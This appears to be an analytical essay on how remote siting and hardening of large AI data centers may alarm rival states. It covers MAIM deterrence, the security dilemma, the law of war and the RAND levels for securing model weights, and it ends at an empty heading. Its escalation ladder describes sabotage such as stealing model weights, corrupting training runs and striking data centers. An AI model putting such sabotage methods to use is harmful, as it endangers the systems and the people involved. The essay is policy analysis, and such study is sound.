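# Remote and Hardened AI Data Centers as Ambiguous Signals to Rival States

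## Why the location and protection of a data center can alarm a rival

An AI data center houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest use as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Some strategists now think about them much as their predecessors thought about missile bases, as sites that a rival state will watch and might one day attack. Some of these strategists want the biggest data centers built far from cities (remote siting), and some want them protected against spies, saboteurs, drones and missiles (hardening, which ranges from vetting staff to building underground). A careful owner would have reason to do either, but so would a state that meant to win a decisive lead in AI before anyone could stop it. A rival may be unable to tell which it faces.

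Suppose an analyst in a rival state sees a satellite image of a data center being built in a desert, beside a new gas-fired power plant large enough to supply a gigawatt. Blast walls surround the halls, and air-defense launchers stand nearby. There could be an innocent explanation, since land and gas are cheap there and anyone who spends tens of billions on equipment will want to protect it from drones. The sensible response would then be to keep photographing the site, and perhaps to build something similar at home. But the same image would also fit an owner that expects an attack because it is planning something that would provoke one. In that case, the rival's position would get worse every month as the walls near completion. It would start looking for employees to recruit and software to corrupt, and it would ask its air force whether a missile could still get through.

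### What a large AI data center consists of

The basic component is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or an equivalent that a company such as Google designs for itself. Technicians mount the chips close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack as a little over two meters tall, with 72 GPUs that together draw more than 100 kilowatts. That would power about 100 American homes and is roughly ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out to chillers or cooling towers around the buildings. Power comes from the public grid, a dedicated power plant (most often gas)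 or both, with diesel generators as backup.

Power is the scarce input, so the industry measures a site's size in megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computers. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, has about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computers use. The Abilene project involves an 875-acre plot, $32 billion for construction and equipment, and about two years of building, and it had some 3,000 workers on site in mid-2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

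Companies put so many chips in one place to train AI models. The chips training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) work on a single calculation and must keep exchanging partial results. Links between distant sites add points of failure, and companies have had little need to split the work. Grok 4, a model from 2025, needed the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI calculated that if this number grew fivefold a year, the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million, half of what Microsoft's planned Fairwater site would hold. Epoch's best guess in 2025 was that training at single sites would remain the norm for two more years, but it called this far from clear because companies might spread training out to use spare power in different places.

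For now, a rival that wants to know where frontier training could happen has only a few very large sites to watch. The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites photograph it, and a workforce of thousands from many firms is hard to vet. Epoch AI considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt because nobody can keep a project of this size secret. But outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the chips in a finished building, let alone for what. Epoch AI's table of record holders lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user, which satellite photographs would not show.

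### Breakout, and the threat to sabotage it

The more alarming explanation of the desert site is that it houses a breakout project, an attempt to build AI so superior that rivals could no longer resist its owner, and to do so before they can stop it. Walls and air defenses do not make the AI more capable, but they give the owner more time to finish it.

The best-known account of how rivals would react is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It distinguishes two grades of advantage that a state might gain from AI far beyond human ability. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic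 monopoly", it could also overcome nuclear deterrence, by locating its rivals' hidden submarines or shooting down whatever they launched. These are conjectures about weapons that nobody has, but the argument depends only on governments taking them seriously enough to fear being second. Governments also have reason to fear that a project's owner will lose control of such a system, which would endanger every other state too.

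From this the three authors derive mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being ruined in return. An attack meant to disable a rival's AI project is, in their vocabulary, a maiming attack. Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to something close to war:

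1. Espionage against the developer's internal messages, its employees' devices and its facilities.
2. Covert sabotage: theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), quiet interference with a training run, cyberattacks that make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on the data center or its power plant, and deletion of code.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical force such as missiles or bombs, on the same targets.
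5. Broader hostilities: a large attack on many data centers, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

The authors expect rivals to rely mainly on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Training runs turn out unpredictably even without interference, so sabotage can pass for ordinary failure, and they call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". The upper rungs still matter as a threat in reserve, and that threat depends on data centers being vulnerable. Nobody can currently defend a building above ground against hypersonic missiles, they write, and burial would multiply construction time and cost. An owner must therefore assume that its project survives only as long as its rivals tolerate it. In their view, this vulnerability keeps the owner from reaching for dominance.

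Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description of the present and a policy worth maintaining. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz separates the two claims and doubts the first, because this kind of deterrence requires every major player to believe that superintelligence is near, that a rival will act to stop it, and that the action will either succeed or end in total war. He points out that states have seldom carried out preventive attacks, even when doing so made strategic sense, and that North Korea built its bomb after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He also doubts that sabotage would delay a rival by more than a few months, or that a conflict would stay limited to AI after missile strikes on data centers.

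These are good reasons to think that MAIM is less automatic than its proponents suggest, but they do less to rule out a dangerous misreading of a data center in the desert. A single government willing to consider a strike could misinterpret a photograph of the site, even without a working deterrence regime among all the great powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work, and considers firing missiles at the data center.

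The same paper notes that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop one could threaten only missile strikes. Yet owners can hardly leave their computers open to intruders, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want model weights kept from terrorists and rogue states. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the regime largely requires security good enough to keep out non-state actors but poor enough to let rival states look in and interfere. It is hard to see how an owner would aim for that level of security, or how an outsider would know that the owner had exceeded it.

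### The security dilemma

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for the way one state's efforts to protect itself can alarm others. John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that where no higher authority keeps order, groups gather power to be safe from one another. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues even if nobody wanted a fight. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the idea its standard form, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is rarely true inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors.

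Robert Jervis argued that two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. When defense has it, a state can make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe, and it can wait to see what others do. When attack has it, states gain by moving first, so governments cannot wait for unambiguous evidence and become quick to read doubtful signs as hostile. The second condition is whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. When they can, peaceful states can recognize each other, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys.

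Data centers do badly on Jervis's first condition if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that missiles or sabotage could disable them. The condition fits imperfectly because Jervis had armies and territory in mind, whereas a state that destroys a data center gains no territory and may well regard the attack as self-defense. The time pressure still applies. If an attack would work today but might fail once the site is hardened, a fearful government has a reason to decide early, on thin evidence.

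The second condition offers less reassurance than it first appears to. Fortifications are Jervis's best example of a purely defensive weapon because they cannot be moved into another country, and neither can a blast wall around a computer hall. But Jervis adds that aggressors want forts too, and Hitler built a line of them just as France built the Maginot Line. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained, in a remark that Churchill recorded, that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel differently about their foreign policies. The forts threatened nobody directly, but they held off the one power that might have intervened while Germany pursued its aims elsewhere. A rival that suspects a breakout project would see the walls around a desert data center in the same way.

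When two states are safe only because each could devastate the other, Jervis writes, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense," because a state that could shield its cities would be free to change the status quo. He counts hardening a missile silo as purely defensive, because it protects the power to retaliate without making a first strike easier. The same physical protection can therefore reassure or alarm a rival, depending on what it covers. Protecting a data center resembles hardening a silo if the center runs commercial services, or military systems that only keep its owner level with its rivals. It resembles shielding cities if the center is about to produce an advantage that nobody can counter, since protection then removes the rival's last means of restraint. Which case applies depends on the computation inside, which outsiders can see least well.

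A state can fail to prove its good intentions even if it takes only defensive measures. Montgomery (2006) explains in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, all states, including greedy ones, adopt defensive measures, so the measures reveal little about motive. If guards and walls become normal at large data centers, they should alarm rivals less but will not reassure them.

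### Location, protection and openness

The owner of a data center decides where to put it, how well to protect it, and how much to let outsiders know about what happens there. People who talk about a secret base in the desert tend to treat these as one decision, but an owner can combine them in any way. For example, a company might build on empty land behind an ordinary fence and publish its plans, while a government might put a cluster under its capital and admit foreign inspectors.

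Location mainly affects who else gets hurt in an attack. A remote site is weak evidence of intent, because cheap power already draws companies to sparsely settled land and distance from users adds little delay. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Protection affects whether an attack would work. Openness affects what a rival knows when it decides whether to attack, and only openness gives direct evidence of what the chips are doing.

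*Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a government program that would gather chips and top researchers in an American "desert compound", which satellites would easily observe and which would "inevitably raise alarm". A few pages later, it advises states to build large data centers in remote places. The two passages are consistent because the compound is alarming for its declared aim of a strategic monopoly, and would be just as alarming in a city.

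The advice to build data centers in remote places follows a principle of nuclear strategy called city avoidance, which keeps likely targets away from where people live. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states formally agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the superpowers limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Even rumors of fortification, they think, could set off fears of a breakout. Both recommendations are meant to keep an attack possible without endangering a city. But because a rival could destroy a remote data center with few deaths, an owner that moves its most valuable machines to one has a stronger motive to fortify it. If it does, the result is a remote, fortified site like the one in the analyst's photograph.

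## Placing large data centers far from cities

City avoidance is meant to limit the consequences if a rival attacks a large data center. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the idea in one short paragraph. A missile aimed at a computer hall can miss, and an accurate one can still start fires or cut the power to nearby homes. In a suburb this would kill bystanders, while in a desert it would mostly harm the people who work at the site. A government faces less public pressure for massive retaliation if it has lost machines and some staff than if it has lost a neighborhood. A remote site also makes it easier to see that the attacker wanted to stop a computation, since there was nothing else nearby to hit. Both governments then have a better chance of stopping before the fighting reaches their cities.

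The early steps of the argument are sounder than the later ones. Distance reduces the number of people within reach of an explosion, although construction can bring thousands of workers to a remote site. But an attack on a data center in the Texas desert would still be an attack on the United States. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, expect a location inside a large country's borders to protect data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A state that launched such an attack would already have accepted a grave confrontation, and a low death toll might not contain it.

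### Missile silos and the "no cities" speech

As a precedent, Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the superpowers' practice of putting missile silos and command posts far from large populations. The American record supports them in part, since sparing civilians was a real consideration, but engineering had already limited the choice of sites. From the mid-1960s the United States kept 1,000 silos for its Minuteman intercontinental missiles on the Great Plains. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* gives three main reasons for the choice. The shortest route to the Soviet Union ran over the North Pole, the distance from the coasts gave more warning of missiles fired from submarines, and an attack on thinly populated land would put fewer lives directly at risk. Another Park Service history adds that the Air Force first considered sites as far south as Georgia, Texas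 and Oklahoma, and moved north when early Minutemen fell short of their intended range of 5,500 miles.

People on the Plains had less reason to like the arrangement. The silo fields were nicknamed the "nuclear sponge" because they would soak up Soviet warheads that might otherwise fall on cities (The Intercept, 2026). The article suggests that data centers may revive the anxieties of that period.

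The phrase "no cities" comes from a commencement address that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave at the University of Michigan in June 1962. In the address, *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), he announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim to destroy the enemy's forces rather than its civilian population, but would hold back enough weapons to destroy the enemy's society if it had to. He said this gave an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities."

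McNamara was talking about where to aim rather than where to build, but an attacker can spare cities only if its targets are somewhere else. A remote data center likewise lets a rival destroy what it fears while doing little other damage. McNamara did not expect this option alone to persuade Moscow to spare cities. He relied on the weapons the United States held in reserve to give Moscow a reason to do so. Keeping an exchange of strikes on data centers limited would require a similar deterrent, and nuclear powers have one, because their nuclear forces would survive the loss of the data centers.

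The Air & Space Forces Association's reprint, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), notes that the speech caused a furor and that McNamara soon played the idea down. Critics in both countries pointed out that weapons able to destroy the enemy's missiles are most useful to the side that fires first, before those missiles have left their silos. A policy McNamara had presented as restraint could therefore look like preparation to attack. Strategists who borrow from this doctrine worry about the same ambiguity in data centers.

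Placing data centers far from cities should protect civilians better than it did with missile silos in one respect. Destroying a silo took a nuclear explosion near the ground, and the fallout would have drifted over towns hundreds of miles away. A conventional missile strike on a data center would not endanger people at that distance. But the Air Force also placed its silos several miles apart so that one warhead could not destroy many of them, whereas a gigawatt campus concentrates its value on a single site. A silo's purpose was also clear, while a rival has to work out whether a data center serves consumers, the military or a breakout project, and a remote location does not resolve that uncertainty.

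### What the law of war requires

Keeping military targets away from civilians is also a legal duty under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the parties to a conflict must "avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas" and must try to move civilians away from them. Both duties apply only "to the maximum extent feasible".

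According to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an encyclopedia article, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. China joined in 1983, so of the two rivals that most concern AI strategists, only China has accepted the rule as treaty law. The United States must still consider civilians when it chooses a site. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security article by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, also requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual contains a corresponding section.

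All of this depends on whether a data center is a "military objective". To qualify, it must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A center that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would normally meet both conditions. A contract between the company and an army is not enough, because the particular building must itself contribute to military action. Past use is not enough either. If a center trained a model now used in a war but has since moved on to other work, destroying it gives the attacker no definite advantage. When in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

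Lawyers disagree about attacks on buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. According to the Just Security article, the prevailing view is that military use of one part makes the whole building a lawful target. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker may then disregard damage to civilian servers inside, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage against the military gain. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is stricter, warning that strikes on data centers risk being indiscriminate and unlawful.

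A suspected breakout project does not fit the definition of a military objective well. It would contribute to military action only in the future, and the Pentagon's manual excludes advantages that are hypothetical or speculative. An attacker would need good evidence that the owner's armed forces were going to use the system. These rules also govern conduct within a war, so a state that struck in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all under the United Nations Charter. The legal case for the missile strikes held in reserve under MAIM is therefore weak. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a purely commercial data center in the middle of a city breaks no rule on siting. The problem starts when the armed forces begin using the building, which can't be moved by then, so a government that expects to use it in wartime has to consider its location before construction starts.

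Some military computing is already in or near American cities. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers for the Pentagon, in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and that Oracle operates Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer visiting at Harvard, told The Intercept that data centers supporting the Pentagon's main cloud-computing contract are lawful targets. An adversary could also accuse the United States of using nearby residents as shields.

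An accusation of shielding would be hard to support from a data center's urban location alone. In law, shielding means deliberately using the presence of civilians to prevent an attack, and companies had ordinary reasons to build near customers and fiber-optic lines. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's shielding also does not release the other from its own duties toward civilians. But if a government moved its most sensitive AI work into a city during a crisis, rivals could argue that it was hiding behind its population, which they could not say of a site in the desert.

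### A cheaper target

Article 57 of the same treaty works against remote sites. An attacker that can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Given two equal clusters of chips, one in a suburb and one in a desert, a law-abiding attacker would hit the one in the desert.

Placing a data center far from cities would keep a conflict small, but it also makes one politically easier to start. Leaders will find a strike easier to order if they expect few deaths, and other countries will probably condemn it less. The owner is also less able to deter a strike, because a threat to start a major war over a remote building is less believable than a threat to avenge a destroyed neighborhood.

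Placing data centers far from cities would reduce civilian deaths in an attack but could make an attack more likely, and which effect is larger depends on what would otherwise deter the attacker. A government convinced that a rival is months away from a strategic monopoly, and that its own survival is at stake, is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of killing some hundreds of foreign civilians. Remote siting would then save those lives without making the attack much more likely. A government that wants to punish or frighten an opponent has a weaker motive, and an expensive target with few people nearby is close to ideal for it. Vogt and Kollars describe data centers as large, fixed and expensive sites that attract adversaries who want to inflict losses or signal resolve. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 look more like this second case than like an attempt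 to stop a rival from gaining a strategic monopoly. Remote siting therefore works best in the extreme crisis for which its proponents recommend it, and may do harm in lesser ones.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that remote sites are partly meant to reduce the deaths a strike would cause. Their regime needs rivals to believe that an attack is possible, and a threat to strike is more believable if few people would die. This reply works only if owners know which projects would provoke an attack. If they do not, placing data centers far from cities leaves harmless projects more exposed to attack, along with the dangerous ones.

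### Where companies build, and why

Companies are choosing rural sites for data centers for reasons unrelated to nuclear strategy. Vogt and Kollars report that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. The largest plans include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site on 13,000 acres in Montana, and a 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. These are proposals at various stages, and each would be several times larger than any data center now running.

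Developers place large data centers far from cities mainly to get electricity. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) notes that connecting to the grid can take years in some parts of the United States. Developers avoid the wait by building a power plant next to the data center, which they do faster in the United States than in most other large economies. The gas plant in the imagined desert photograph would be normal commercial practice. Such a plant needs land and a pipeline, and both are easier to find away from towns.

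Local politics also pushes data centers away from cities. Residents object to the noise, the water use and the effect on power prices, and few people defend a campus that employs so few once it is finished. Brookings notes that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with support from both parties, and that some governors want to tax the electricity the centers consume. Meanwhile, many states exempt the equipment from sales tax to attract investment. Developers looking for a county that has spare power and welcomes data centers will often choose a sparsely populated one.

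Distance matters even less for training than for answering users' questions (inference), because no user is waiting for a response during a training run. Brookings uses this distinction to explain why companies can consider putting training clusters abroad, and the same reasoning applies to remote domestic sites. The training clusters that a rival would most want to watch are therefore also the easiest data centers to place far from cities.

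"Rural" is a loose category, however, and the 67 percent covers data centers of every kind. The three largest AI sites on Epoch AI's list are not especially remote. New Carlisle, Indiana, is a small town a short drive from the city of South Bend. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, in a metropolitan area of more than a million people, and Stargate Abilene is on the edge of a city of about 125,000. Developers leave the big cities for cheap land and quick access to power, but they do not necessarily go far enough to keep an attack away from homes, so governments that want that distance will have to ask for it.

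Placing data centers far from a capital can also make another region a target. Vogt and Kollars point out that companies are building new data centers in southern Taiwan, away from densely populated Taipei. Most invasion scenarios focus on the major ports and the area around the capital. They argue that a cluster in the south could give China another point of leverage, and Chinese forces might try to seize the machines intact.

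### The desert or the declared aim

*Superintelligence Strategy* advises building data centers remotely but also warns about a "desert compound." The two are consistent because the warning concerns a project whose declared aim is a strategic monopoly. The details of that project help separate the effect of its location from the effects of its other features.

The idea of the compound comes from a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors picture the government using the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to channel AI chips into the compound. In their scenario, many of the researchers the government gathered there would necessarily be Chinese nationals.

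Most of the alarm over a government AI project in the desert comes from its aim and from the state's mobilization of chips and people, rather than from its remote location. If the same chips belonged to a cloud company with a published list of customers, the site would resemble the campuses that developers are planning across the American West. Moving the government's project to a suburb of Chicago would only increase the number of people an attack would kill.

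Moving researchers to a remote data center may be the most telling physical sign. Engineers can run a training job from another city, so a company has little commercial reason to house them on site. Manhattan Project scientists lived at Los Alamos largely for secrecy. Housing for several hundred researchers at a remote campus would need explaining in a way that the chips would not.

If the declared aim of monopoly causes the alarm, a government that wants a monopoly will learn not to declare it. Its rival will then have only circumstantial signs to go on, and distance from cities is one of the weaker ones. The passage about the compound is an American forecast of how China would react rather than evidence that Chinese officials see a data center in the desert this way.

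### Federal land and military bases

The American government's offer of its own land is the closest thing to a real compound. In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Departments of Energy and Defense to find sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The Energy Department published a list of 16 possible sites in April. In July President Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, and the department chose four sites to begin with: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases.

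The stated reasons for using the Energy Department's sites were that they have power lines and plenty of land, and that federal ownership promised faster permits. But an analyst in Beijing would also know the sites' history. The Manhattan Project enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb at Oak Ridge, and Savannah River made plutonium and tritium for later warheads. When the department published its list of sites, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project. The tenants may be commercial and their work routine, but the government had stated something close to the declared aim that makes the desert compound alarming, and had tied it to specific sites.

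Military land is not always remote. Of the five bases, Edwards is in the Mojave Desert, while Davis-Monthan is in Tucson. But being on a base changes how an outsider will understand a data center. Klonowska and Schmitt note that the Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States, except on Defense Department premises or with special permission. An American data center overseas is therefore considerably more likely to have a military use if it is on a base. In the United States, being on a base is weaker evidence of military use, because the military may use commercial centers anywhere in the country and may lease its land to companies unrelated to defense.

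Putting a data center on a military base can help protect civilians if the armed forces are its only users. The Just Security article recommends separating military computing from civilian services where possible, citing South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center. A North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilians because the center held only defense data. If a data center on a base also serves a company's ordinary customers, their data is stored inside a military target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that mixing military and civilian computing could raise further legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or increases the harm to civilians.

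Putting a data center on a military base also changes what a rival can infer from its defenses and how an attack on it would be understood. Every base has guards, fences and perhaps air defenses, so their presence does not show that anyone thought the data center needed them. A strike on the data center would also be a strike on the armed forces. It might kill soldiers or damage aircraft, and commanders under fire could not be sure that the attacker wanted to destroy only the computers. Building away from cities is meant to keep a limited attack recognizable as limited, and putting a site on an active base loses much of that benefit even if the nearest town is far away. The same concern applies to a civilian campus near an air base, such as a very large one in Abu Dhabi.

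### China's western provinces

In 2022 the Chinese government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national program to move computing away from the country's crowded coast, and designated eight regional hubs. Some are in the east, near users around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Others are in interior provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, which have cheaper power and, in several cases, cool weather that makes cooling cheaper. Work that must respond quickly can stay near the coast while storage and training move inland. The reasons for building inland are the same as in Texas, but in China the government chose the regions.

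Developers have also gone to Xinjiang, in the far west, which is not one of the eight hubs. Bloomberg News reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Much of the activity was in Yiwu, a desert county with abundant wind and solar power. The figures came from plans and permits, and Bloomberg did not establish that the companies had obtained the chips, which American rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. Yiwu is in Hami prefecture, where American researchers using satellite images found a field of new missile silos in 2021. The prefecture is about the size of Greece, so the shared location does not link the two projects, but an analyst who expected the worst could treat an ordinary data center and a nuclear buildup as related.

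*Data Centers at Risk*, published by the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes a 2024 Chinese initiative to build more than 300 data centers that "explicitly combine commercial and defense functions". It contrasts an American system that relies on markets with a Chinese one that treats computing as defense infrastructure. The claim deserves caution because it is made in passing in an article mostly about copper, transformers and other supplies. The article also urges Washington to designate its own "National Compute Nodes", which would serve both the economy and the military, and to defend them like strategic ports and air bases. If Washington did so, a Chinese analyst could likewise describe American data centers as combining commercial and defense functions.

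Iran also cited how Amazon's Gulf data centers were used when it explained its attacks on them. Its state television said they supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, although it remains unclear whether they did. Neither example shows that a remote location would reassure anyone who already believes a data center has a hostile purpose.

### Under the sea and in orbit

A few projects go beyond remote land sites and put computing hardware underwater or in orbit. Microsoft sank a sealed container of servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018 and raised it two years later, but has since ended the program. A Chinese company has installed underwater modules off Hainan. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Google plans to put two test satellites in orbit by early 2027. None of these projects has nearly as many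 chips as a breakout would need.

If data centers in orbit and on the seabed grew, an attacker would no longer have to consider nearby residents, and an attack would kill even fewer people than one on a remote site on land. However, blowing up a satellite scatters debris that can destroy the attacker's own satellites as well as other states', which gives spacefaring states some reason for restraint. Sabotage on the seabed carries less risk, because a state can cut a cable and let others blame a ship's anchor. Foreign inspectors would also have great difficulty visiting a data center in orbit, whereas they could still drive to one in Texas or Gansu.

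## What hardening protects against and what it costs

Hardening ranges from a badge reader at the gate to a cavern under a mountain, and each measure stops only some attackers. Thieves try to copy a model unnoticed, while saboteurs, who may be employees with authorized access (insiders), try to make the computers fail. Cheap drones can fly over a fence with a modest explosive charge. Ballistic and hypersonic missiles carry a much larger one and arrive at several times the speed of sound. Owners have put most of their effort into keeping out unauthorized people and malicious software, and very little of that would help against a missile.

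### Vetting and access control

Guards, fences, cameras and background checks are the cheapest and most common measures. AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, found that 84 percent of the people it surveyed had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years. They most often added surveillance, vetted contractors more strictly or strengthened the perimeter. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) also mentions biometric checkpoints and robot guard dogs.

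Such measures keep out burglars and casual saboteurs. They do less against an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, because they have a valid badge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for companies that expect to be a top target of the most capable states, proposes much stricter measures. The rooms that hold the most sensitive computers would have no windows, and shielding would keep radio signals from leaking out. People would enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors that stops anyone slipping in behind someone else. Only staff with the highest of five clearance grades could go in without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times, so a foreign service would need to recruit two people instead of one.

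Hardening mainly slows a company down. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the standard. In a talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she said that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that the companies rely heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens, and that the strict separation of teams usual in secret programs would reduce productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get the leading engineers to move to the desert. The draft standard instead lets staff work over encrypted links from secured offices in cities such as San Francisco, so an owner could protect itself well against spies without housing its researchers at a remote campus.

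### Keeping model weights from thieves

A model's weights are the product of the whole training effort, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they take up terabytes, which is too much for anyone to memorize. One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than three weeks to extract a two-terabyte model, and guards would have that long to notice. Owners can also add encryption, chips that run only approved software, and a network with no connection to the outside world.

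The usual scale for such protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Physical measures added |
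|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | More guards, a detailed log of all access, no devices near the equipment |
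| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. Thiergart estimated in May 2025, from informal contacts, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

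Several groups have since built on the scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends it to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Its draft covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. A company that followed this advice would build shielded, windowless halls well before it had a model that needed them.

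RAND's study covers only the theft of model weights. Its list of attacks includes an armed break-in and even a military takeover, but only as ways to get the weights, so a missile strike falls outside its scope. The SL5 draft also aims to keep the model intact and the computers running. It considers attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its list of attack routes includes physical intrusion but not drones or missiles.

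Protection against theft can make disruption worse. At SL5, RAND puts secrecy so far ahead of uptime that technicians are not allowed to connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Successful sabotage would therefore probably cause a longer stoppage than in an ordinary data center. Still, most of the measures help against both theft and sabotage. For example, a hacker who cannot reach the network cannot copy or corrupt the weights.

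For this reason the top level conflicts with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues compare low, medium and high degrees of control over AI and recommend medium control throughout. For information security, medium control means keeping out well-financed terrorist groups, roughly SL3. Their high-control option includes protection against the most capable states, alongside a government project for strategic monopoly. A main use case in the SL5 draft is a company close to fully automating AI research. By MAIM's reasoning, such a company's project is among those rivals would most want to be able to sabotage.

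### Government standards and the case for a new secure site

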